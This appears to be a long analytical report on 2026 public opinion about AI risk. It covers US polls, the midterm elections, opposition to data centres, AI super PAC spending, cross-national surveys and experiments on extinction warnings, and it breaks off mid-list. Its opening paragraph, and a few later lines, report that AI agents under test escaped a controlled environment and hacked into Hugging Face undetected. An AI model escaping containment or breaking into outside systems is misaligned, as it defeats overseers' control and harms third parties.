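In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over fears that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Blaze Media reports that these warnings prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to write a blog post in favour of slowing development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

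In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be tens of millions of people.

### Which answers moved

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare. Polls that ask only similar questions are of little use. In March 2026, for example, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that figure could include people who were worried about nuclear weapons rather than AI.

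Even when two polls use identical wording, the margin of error on the change between them is about 1.4 times the margin on each poll, because both results contain sampling error. For two typical national polls, a shift of less than four or five points could easily be due to chance.

The Reuters/Ipsos question closest to the warnings is whether AI could put humankind's future at risk. About the same share agreed in October 2026 as in August 2025, so the intervening news had no visible net effect. The share who said AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, which The Straits Times reported as the highest reading since the question began in March. But the rise is within the margin of error for the change, which is about four points with 1,277 respondents. The August 2026 poll is also not a clean baseline for the Hugging Face break-in, which was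 already public by then.

The biggest movement in the American polls came before any of these events. In April 2025, 44% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and by March 2026 55% did. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, since their share fell by seven points while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. People were also using AI more, with 51% having researched a topic with it, up from 37%, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the more negative views. When Quinnipiac University Poll repeated the daily-life question in late September 2026, after the break-in and the warnings, 53%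 expected more harm than good.

The best-designed repeat survey was completed just before the news broke. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a random panel in February and March 2026 and again between mid-June and 19 July, and 1,241 people answered both times. Their views of AI's likely impact on the country and of government regulation showed no statistically significant change, but opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12 points.

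| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin on the change | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | about 5 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The same question | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | about 5 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | about 4 | Reuters/Ipsos |
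| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | −2 | 4.8 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | +3 | 4.7 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | +12 | 4.9 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

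Annenberg calculated its own margins. The others are rough estimates from sample sizes and published margins. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures where the pollster gives them.

YouGov has the longest series on extinction itself, asking how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In spring 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement that May, and in November YouGov (2023) found 43%. MarketingProfs reports that concern had fallen to 36% by late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Campaigners and sceptics can both cite this series, because concern rose between late 2024 and June 2025 but only returned to about its 2023 level.

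The totals also don't show how the mix of worried people changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals is well beyond sampling error, even for a subgroup of a few hundred people. The warnings could have caused it, but they were addressed to everyone, and concern among conservatives barely changed. Another possible cause is President Trump's public support for fast AI development, which gave his opponents a reason to distrust it. Two polls three years apart can't show when liberals became more worried.

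Some evidence indicates that views of the president's record on AI worsened. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Amherst Poll, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans said in September that he had handled the issue poorly, up seven points since March. With a sample of 1,000, the increase is probably more than chance, though his general unpopularity may explain it.

YouGov itself thinks worry grew in September. In its poll of 18–21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's flat result, because people can come to see the risks as more serious without expecting more harm in daily life. But the random samples of Quinnipiac and Annenberg are a better guide to small changes than YouGov's opt-in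 panel.

Other surveys suggest that young adults' attitudes to AI were worsening before the summer's events. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) is based on interviews from 22–28 June, before the break-in. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, with the largest change among young adults.

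The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about slowing AI down and banning some advanced systems. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyse the answers in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* and describe them as a baseline, so a comparable survey now would be valuable. They found that support for restrictions was higher among people who saw more risk and lower among people who trusted AI companies. That suggests an incident could increase support for regulation by damaging trust in the companies, even if nobody became more afraid of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but there is no earlier figure to compare that with.

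### Why a flat line is hard to read

On some questions, most people were already worried, and those who weren't were likely to be the hardest to reach or persuade, so a small change in opinion would not show that the warnings failed. The people most likely to notice a resignation at an AI company were also more likely to be worried already. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents, MarketingProfs reports. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that half of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it in general, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

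Poll questions can also miss changes in why people are worried. A man who thought in June that AI would do more harm than good because it might take his job, and decided in September that it might also kill his children, would give Quinnipiac the same answer both times. Even a real shift of three points, or about eight million adults, would be hard to distinguish from chance in polls of this size.

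A third possibility is that concern would have fallen without the warnings, though nobody has shown this. Worry about extinction can fade, as it did in YouGov's polls, where it dropped ten points between spring 2023 and late 2024. If it would otherwise have faded again in 2026, news that kept it level would have had an effect that a before-and-after comparison could not detect.

However, the argument that concern was already too high to rise fits some poll questions better than others. In September, only 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect and 11% said it was positive. The remaining half held neither view and could have shifted, but few did. The events of 2026 probably did not produce a large, general change in attitudes within a few weeks, though a small or slower change is possible.

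Annenberg interviewed the same people more than once, which is a better way to look for an effect on opinion. Comparing each person's own answers narrowed the margin of error on the change in views of AI's impact from 4.8 points to 3.7. The averages stayed flat, but individuals were less consistent. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same relative position. Some of that inconsistency comes from careless answers, but some respondents probably did change their minds, in opposite directions. A third round of interviews with the same people could show whether views changed differently among those who followed the September news and those who missed it.

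### How much AI counted when people voted

In June, 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues. In a November poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, fewer than said the same of corruption or the cost of living. The two questions are too different to show whether AI became more important to voters. Voters could pick only two issues in June but could call several crucial in November. The November question also included data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, which many voters had strong feelings about for other reasons.

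AI scores much lower when polls make voters choose between issues, and this remained true right up to the election. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank sceptical of AI regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Yet when voters rated the subject on its own, 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called it a crucial or major factor.

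Both sets of figures can be right, but a legislator who wants to know whether ignoring AI will lose votes should give more weight to the forced choices, because an election is also a forced choice. The same caution applies to the 71% of registered voters who preferred candidates supporting stricter AI guardrails in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Those voters stated a preference without having to give anything up for it.

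AI may not stay a low priority for voters. In a discussion of the June poll, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument suggested that AI remains a theoretical danger for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion. Voters disliked the idea of ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worried that AI, too, would need a crisis before voters reacted. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that most voters had no dealings with, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to an incident that cut off their electricity or emptied their bank accounts.

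Party lines also looked less settled on AI than on older issues. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 42% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 29% the Republicans, but 16% had no opinion, compared with 4 to 6% on the other six issues.

### Why people oppose data centres

Data centres, the part of the AI industry that voters could see, became the main AI issue of the campaign. In March, Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, called them one of the most potent AI-related battles of the midterms. Opposition grew during the year. Annenberg's 12-point increase included a rise from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. In Pennsylvania, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that opposition to a local AI data centre rose from 68% in February to 74% in July, although that change is only about as large as the margin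 of error.

Most of this opposition seems to be about the buildings. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the pollsters offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not cite a fear of superintelligence. In the UMass Amherst poll, respondents mentioned the environment, land use, local disruption and bills, but also a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

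CBS News' exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), also found that views of data centres were somewhat related to views of AI. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

Annenberg's figures suggest that opposition to data centres is only loosely connected to fear of AI. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups were almost equally opposed to data centres nearby, at 64% and 60%. Opposition to data centres also rose by 12 points while views of AI's impact stayed flat, so fear of AI probably isn't driving the increase. Neither Annenberg nor CBS asked about extinction in connection with data centres.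 People who object to a data centre near them might be happy to have it built in the next county, which would do nothing to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. The results show strong local opposition, particularly in Ohio, but they are not a national vote on AI. Cato reports that Senator Bernie Sanders nevertheless took them as a reason to call for a national ban on data centres.

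The effect on candidates is harder to judge. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Two winning Democrats, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. CBS found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic, but also that most Republicans opposed one and still voted mostly for Republican candidates. The exit polls do not identify voters who switched parties because of data centres, so they cannot show that the issue won seats.

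### What the election money bought

Investors, executives and at least one company in the AI industry spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

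Most of the contest was between two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among its other biggest donors. Public First, which is not the London firm that polled for Politico, wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic.

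Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the candidate it targeted but did not get a nominee who rejected regulation.

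In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates who were already likely to win. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network had started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

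Most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a tally of the closest races that Stan cites from Fortune, so Public First was generous to its own side when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, and a committee that backed them for reasons unrelated to AI would also have done badly. In a Quinnipiac poll five weeks before the election, voters preferred Democratic control of the House by 51% to 39%, and 61% disapproved of the president's performance. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress.

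Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but neither its failure to win seats nor Bores's defeat shows whether voters accept the case for extinction risk. The campaigns in South Carolina, Ohio and Texas attacked data centres, and in New York two candidates who both favoured AI safety competed for the same seat. To learn whether fear of superintelligence changed any votes, exit pollsters would have to ask voters about it separately from data centres, and then ask whether they would have chosen a different candidate without it.

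## What people in other countries think

An agreement to limit superintelligence would also have to bind governments and companies outside the United States. Pollsters have asked about AI in dozens of countries, but the largest surveys measure how people feel about AI in general. Pollsters have asked about catastrophe or loss of control in fewer countries.

### What the international surveys ask

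Pew Research Center has the most careful samples. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and met them face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, so they could reach adults who are never online. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Americans and Italians were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 50%, and South Koreans the least, at 16%. The question did not mention catastrophe, so the results don't distinguish people worried about extinction from people worried about fake videos.

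The polling company Ipsos asks a narrower question in its 32-country AI Monitor. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that "products and services using AI" make 62% of Britons nervous, against an average of 50%, and excite only 29%. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mainly about whether they trust and use AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on all three surveys. Majorities in most countries say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though nervousness is growing. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic and trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

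The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. This can uncover arguments that people in distant places share. But a thousand people spread over 60 countries is about 17 from each, which is far too few to show what people in any one country think.

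In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, the London firm that polled for Politico. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. That is far more than the share of American voters who named AI as a top issue, but a concern for the next five years may not affect how people vote this year. People who chose AI development may also have been thinking of their jobs rather than superintelligence.

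Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a website that groups published poll results by subject, has the widest collection of questions about catastrophe. Its questions on extinction or catastrophic risk come from ten countries and average about 49% agreement. This average mixes different questions, and answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording, as the American polls show, so it does not mean that half the world expects a catastrophe. The site had five questions on banning superintelligence, all from one organisation in one country.

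In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, close to the share of Americans who support a ban until safety is proven. Unease about AI often has causes other than superintelligence. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, but their top concerns are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. Its summary also states that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the figure is 46%.

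### What predicts support for rules in Germany

The most detailed European study of who supports regulation covers only Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm Forsa conducted for the federal government in June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. About 70% agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, including 40% who agreed strongly, although people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated both figures.

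Cremaschi and his co-authors fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help predict which others. Three things predicted support for legal requirements: what people thought of the European Union's planned AI rules, how they intended to vote, and whether they had recently come across AI in the media. Support was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else, including non-voters. Even among people who considered the EU's rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

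Fear of losing control of AI was by far the best predictor of whether people thought the EU's rules went far enough, but it hardly helped to predict whether they wanted legal requirements at all. Of those who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear. A plausible explanation is that nearly everyone wants some law, whatever they think of the danger, and fear affects how strict they want it to be. The survey cannot prove this, because the researchers assumed that voting intention could influence attitudes to AI but not the reverse.

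Opinions about the EU's rules were also less settled than they appear. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, but just 8% said they did not know whether the rules were appropriate, so many must have formed a view during the interview.

### Choosing between policy designs in seven countries

People can easily support "regulation" when a survey question offers no alternative. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people choose between policies. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults from its online panels, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered their main hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose these to fit the results.

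Respondents first said how risky and how predictable AI seemed to them and whether it needed regulation. They also said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that reduced its sovereignty. They then read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in one area (the workplace, policing or warfare) and chose between two proposed regulations. Each proposal had three features:

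- its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against harm from AI or to strengthen innovation
- its authors were either government authorities or technology firms
- it applied either nationally or internationally.

A computer combined the features at random. Each respondent made three choices in each area, nine in all, and rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. Because the other features varied at random, any consistent advantage for international proposals must be because they are international.

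Safety had the largest effect on respondents' choices, and they chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They favored government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about three points each. These gaps slightly understate the preferences, because the two proposals in a pair had the same purpose, or the same level (national or international), about 43% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the purposes differed, and the international proposal about 53% of the time when the levels differed.

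The 53 to 47 preference for international rules is mild. Respondents chose whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, so the order affected their choices more than whether the rules were international. The order was random, which keeps this effect from biasing the results. The advantage of international rules was also about three points larger in the third area a person considered than in the first, which also suggests that some people were forming their opinions during the survey.

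| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
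| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The Chinese and Indian results on safety are in the same direction as the others. Lundgren and Tallberg's supplement describes both as just short of statistical significance, but both reach the usual threshold when the answers are unweighted.

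People who would accept some loss of sovereignty to solve global problems preferred international rules, while those who would not had essentially no preference either way. But the proposals did not mention any loss of sovereignty, so a respondent could choose "international level" without picturing foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. The experiment may therefore overstate support for a treaty with real enforcement.

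However, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's AI can harm another's people. A superintelligent system that escaped control would also endanger people across borders, so support for international rules might be higher for superintelligence too. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about superintelligence, and their proposals regulated AI rather than halting it.

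Unlike the German study, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation. The two results are compatible because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, while Germans' choice of party also reflects their trust in institutions and whom they listen to. In the seven-country data, support for regulation rose with perceived risk, knowledge of AI, age, education and income.

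### What surveys can show in China

China matters more to any agreement than any country except the United States, and its public is among the hardest to survey. Pew's 25-country survey did not include it. In the seven-country study, Chinese respondents gave the strongest support for regulating AI, and their answers varied the least. This may reflect real consensus, but respondents may instead have been cautious or heard only one side.

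Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much caution affects survey answers. They show people several statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of the sample sees one extra, sensitive statement, and researchers use the difference between the two groups' averages to estimate how many people agree with it without exposing anyone. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found support for the government about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Answers about AI may be less distorted, since most questions about it are far less dangerous to answer. But asking people whether they trust the government to regulate AI is close to asking what they think of the government.

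The conjoint experiment offers some protection against people giving politically safe answers, because a person who picks a proposal never has to say which feature appealed to them. It probably works best for the choice between safety and innovation, since the Chinese state promotes both. A preference for government authorities over technology firms is harder to take at face value. The preference for national rules is also hard to interpret, because the Chinese government publicly supports international cooperation on AI but also insists on national sovereignty, so it is unclear which answer a cautious citizen would consider safe.

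Even honest survey answers depend on what people have been able to read. A survey of Chinese citizens can show what they think given the information that reaches them, but not what they would think after months of the open argument about extinction that Americans heard in 2026. A survey experiment could still test how they react to a particular text, because caution about answering candidly should affect those who read it and the comparison group about equally.

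The sample is also a problem. In the seven-country study, 46% of Chinese respondents had a high level of education, and no respondent was given a weight below 0.75, so the highly educated must make up at least a third of the weighted sample. In China's 2020 census, about 15% of the population had been to university or college. The researchers may define high education more broadly, but villagers and factory workers are probably heavily underrepresented.

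### Why averages across countries mislead

Respondents preferred international rules when results from the seven countries were pooled. But of the two countries that lead AI development, respondents in one preferred national rules and those in the other had no clear preference. The pooled figure also weights the countries about equally rather than by population, so South Africa's 60 million people count for about as much as India's 1.4 billion.

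Translating a survey question can change its meaning. English distinguishes safety, which includes protection from accidents, from security against attackers, but Chinese and German normally use a single word for both. A German respondent who wants AI regulated for *Sicherheit* may be thinking of hackers, while a British respondent who reads "safety" may be thinking of a system that malfunctions.

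People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than respondents elsewhere did, including those they went on to reject. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to answering habits and rely more on the forced choices, where people who give high ratings have no more influence than people who give low ones. Pew's scale may have a similar problem. South Korea looks like the least worried country, with 16% mainly concerned, but 61% said they were equally concerned and excited. If some of them chose the middle answer out of politeness or modesty, the 34-point gap between South Korea and the United States overstates the difference in concern.

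Missing answers distort comparisons with poorer countries. In the full results from Pew Research Center (2025), 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement, compared with 1 to 3% of people in most rich countries. The published chart shows that 19% of Indians and 29% of Germans are mainly concerned. Among people who gave an answer, the figures are 26% and 29%, which narrows the gap from 10 points to 3. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so many did not yet know of anything to be concerned about.

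In India, 89% of people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in Pew's survey. In Greece, where far more people had heard of AI, only 22% did. Pew found that trust in a government to regulate AI closely follows people's general view of that government, so the Indian figure probably reflects attitudes to the Indian state more than views on AI policy.

Online panels miss the poor, and weighting can only partly correct for this. Only 5% of the Indian respondents in the seven-country study had little education. To compensate, Dynata counted some people's answers up to 17 times, so a few dozen careless or unusual people could move the national result. By a standard formula for the precision lost to weighting, the 2,060 Indian interviews are only as precise as about 300 unweighted ones. The South African sample is also equivalent to about 300 interviews and the British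 sample to about 440, while the American and Chinese samples lose little precision. In India, 53% of respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question carefully, compared with 29% in South Africa. The overall results hardly changed when the researchers left out everyone who had failed, so inattention seems to have added noise rather than bias.

### What this implies for an agreement

Public opinion does not look like the main obstacle to shared safety rules. People did not favour innovation over safety in any of the seven countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a 2025 review of surveys, finds general support for careful management of AI and for international governance, but low to moderate trust in companies or governments to manage it well. Ready Research puts average support for international governance at about 62% across ten countries, but respondents seldom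 have to give anything up to agree.

Chinese respondents most favoured national rules, whether for safety or for innovation. Americans wanted safety but had no preference about the level at which rules were made. Both publics might therefore accept matching national laws, in which each state bans the same systems and enforces the ban at home, more readily than an international regulator. Each side would still need a way to check on the other, and trust is low. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, while 53% trusted the European Union. That might make Europeans more acceptable as inspectors, although trusting the EU to regulate AI is very different from consenting to European inspectors.

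The people who would negotiate an agreement may also care less about safety than those they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with respondents who had none of the three. Safety's lead over innovation was more than eight points smaller in the first group. The comparison was exploratory, and diplomats are not typical of elites. Still, a government that consults mainly people like its own officials could underestimate how much caution the public would accept.

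None of these surveys asked people in both China and the United States whether they would accept a limit on superintelligence if the other country accepted the same one, so the seven-country results support only the weaker conclusion that neither public has ruled out safety rules or shown that it would accept foreign supervision to get them.

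## Randomised experiments on how the risk is described

Polls can show how many people worry about AI, but not whether a different description of the danger would worry more of them. Survey experiments can, because they randomly assign which text, if any, each person reads. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics and even traits that nobody measured.

### How to read an effect size

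Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on extinction warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed some people news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence and showed a control group nothing. In the first of their three studies, the headlines raised people's rating of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

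If the control group averaged 3.00, the readers would average 3.28, which would happen if, for example, 28 in every 100 moved up one step and the rest didn't move. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If that was about 1.1 here, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the effect was a quarter of a standard deviation, which most social scientists would call small. A randomly chosen reader would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reader about 57% of the time (splitting ties evenly), compared with 50% if the headlines had no effect. An effect of that size can matter when a message reaches millions of people, but five headlines are unlikely to turn a sceptic into a campaigner.

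### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi tested a common objection to extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from harm AI already does. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, also cites a Washington Post piece that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The critics reason that if public attention is limited, discussing extinction leaves less of it for biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

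Hoes and Gilardi ran the three studies in 2024 on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Besides the extinction and control groups, one group read headlines about AI's immediate harms and another read headlines about its benefits. Each reader saw five headlines, each with the article's opening lines. ChatGPT had rewritten all of this text from real articles in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in tone.

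Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
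| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

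Researchers usually treat a result as more than chance if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 even if no headline had any effect, so the table gives the study's stricter, adjusted P values.

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, readers should have rated those harms lower. Instead, they rated them slightly higher on capability and likelihood, though mostly not by enough to rule out chance. In the May study, however, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that missed the threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. That result shouldn't be dismissed, but the larger June study found a small rise in the same rating. The June study's unadjusted P value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.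 A large distraction effect on individuals therefore looks unlikely, but a very small one remains possible.

In the June study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they rated the two as having about the same impact if they occurred, which is odd if they were picturing the death of everyone on Earth. Perhaps the scale did not go high enough to show a difference, or perhaps many did not take the scenario literally.

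Ratings also let people report more worry about every risk at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and enforcement cases rather than survey readers.

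In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", but she does not claim to have settled the larger dispute. She also does not seem to side with those who warn of extinction. When she announced the results, she referred to "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes extinction seriously, calls "totally inappropriate". The commentary adds that any bias the phrase reveals would have worked against the finding.

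### What one sitting with frightening articles changed

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, rather than headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether it matters that writers describe AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this language makes AI seem more capable and independent than it is.

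Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues collected 900 responses on Prolific from Americans with no background in computer science. They kept the 815 from people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Most participants read neutral explanations of either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Half of these explanations used human terms and half avoided them. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

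The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they could find evidence that an effect was absent, not just fail to detect one. On 12 of 13 outcomes, the results were roughly four to nine times as likely if human terms had no effect as if they had a meaningful one. The thirteenth, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Writing that AI might "want" to survive therefore probably neither helps nor hurts a campaigner much in a single article, although years of such language could have an effect that a one-sitting experiment would not detect.

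A fifth group, of 97 people after exclusions, read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. They included it to check that one sitting could shift opinions at all. It contained excerpts from three published texts:

- an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety
- a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google and warning of danger
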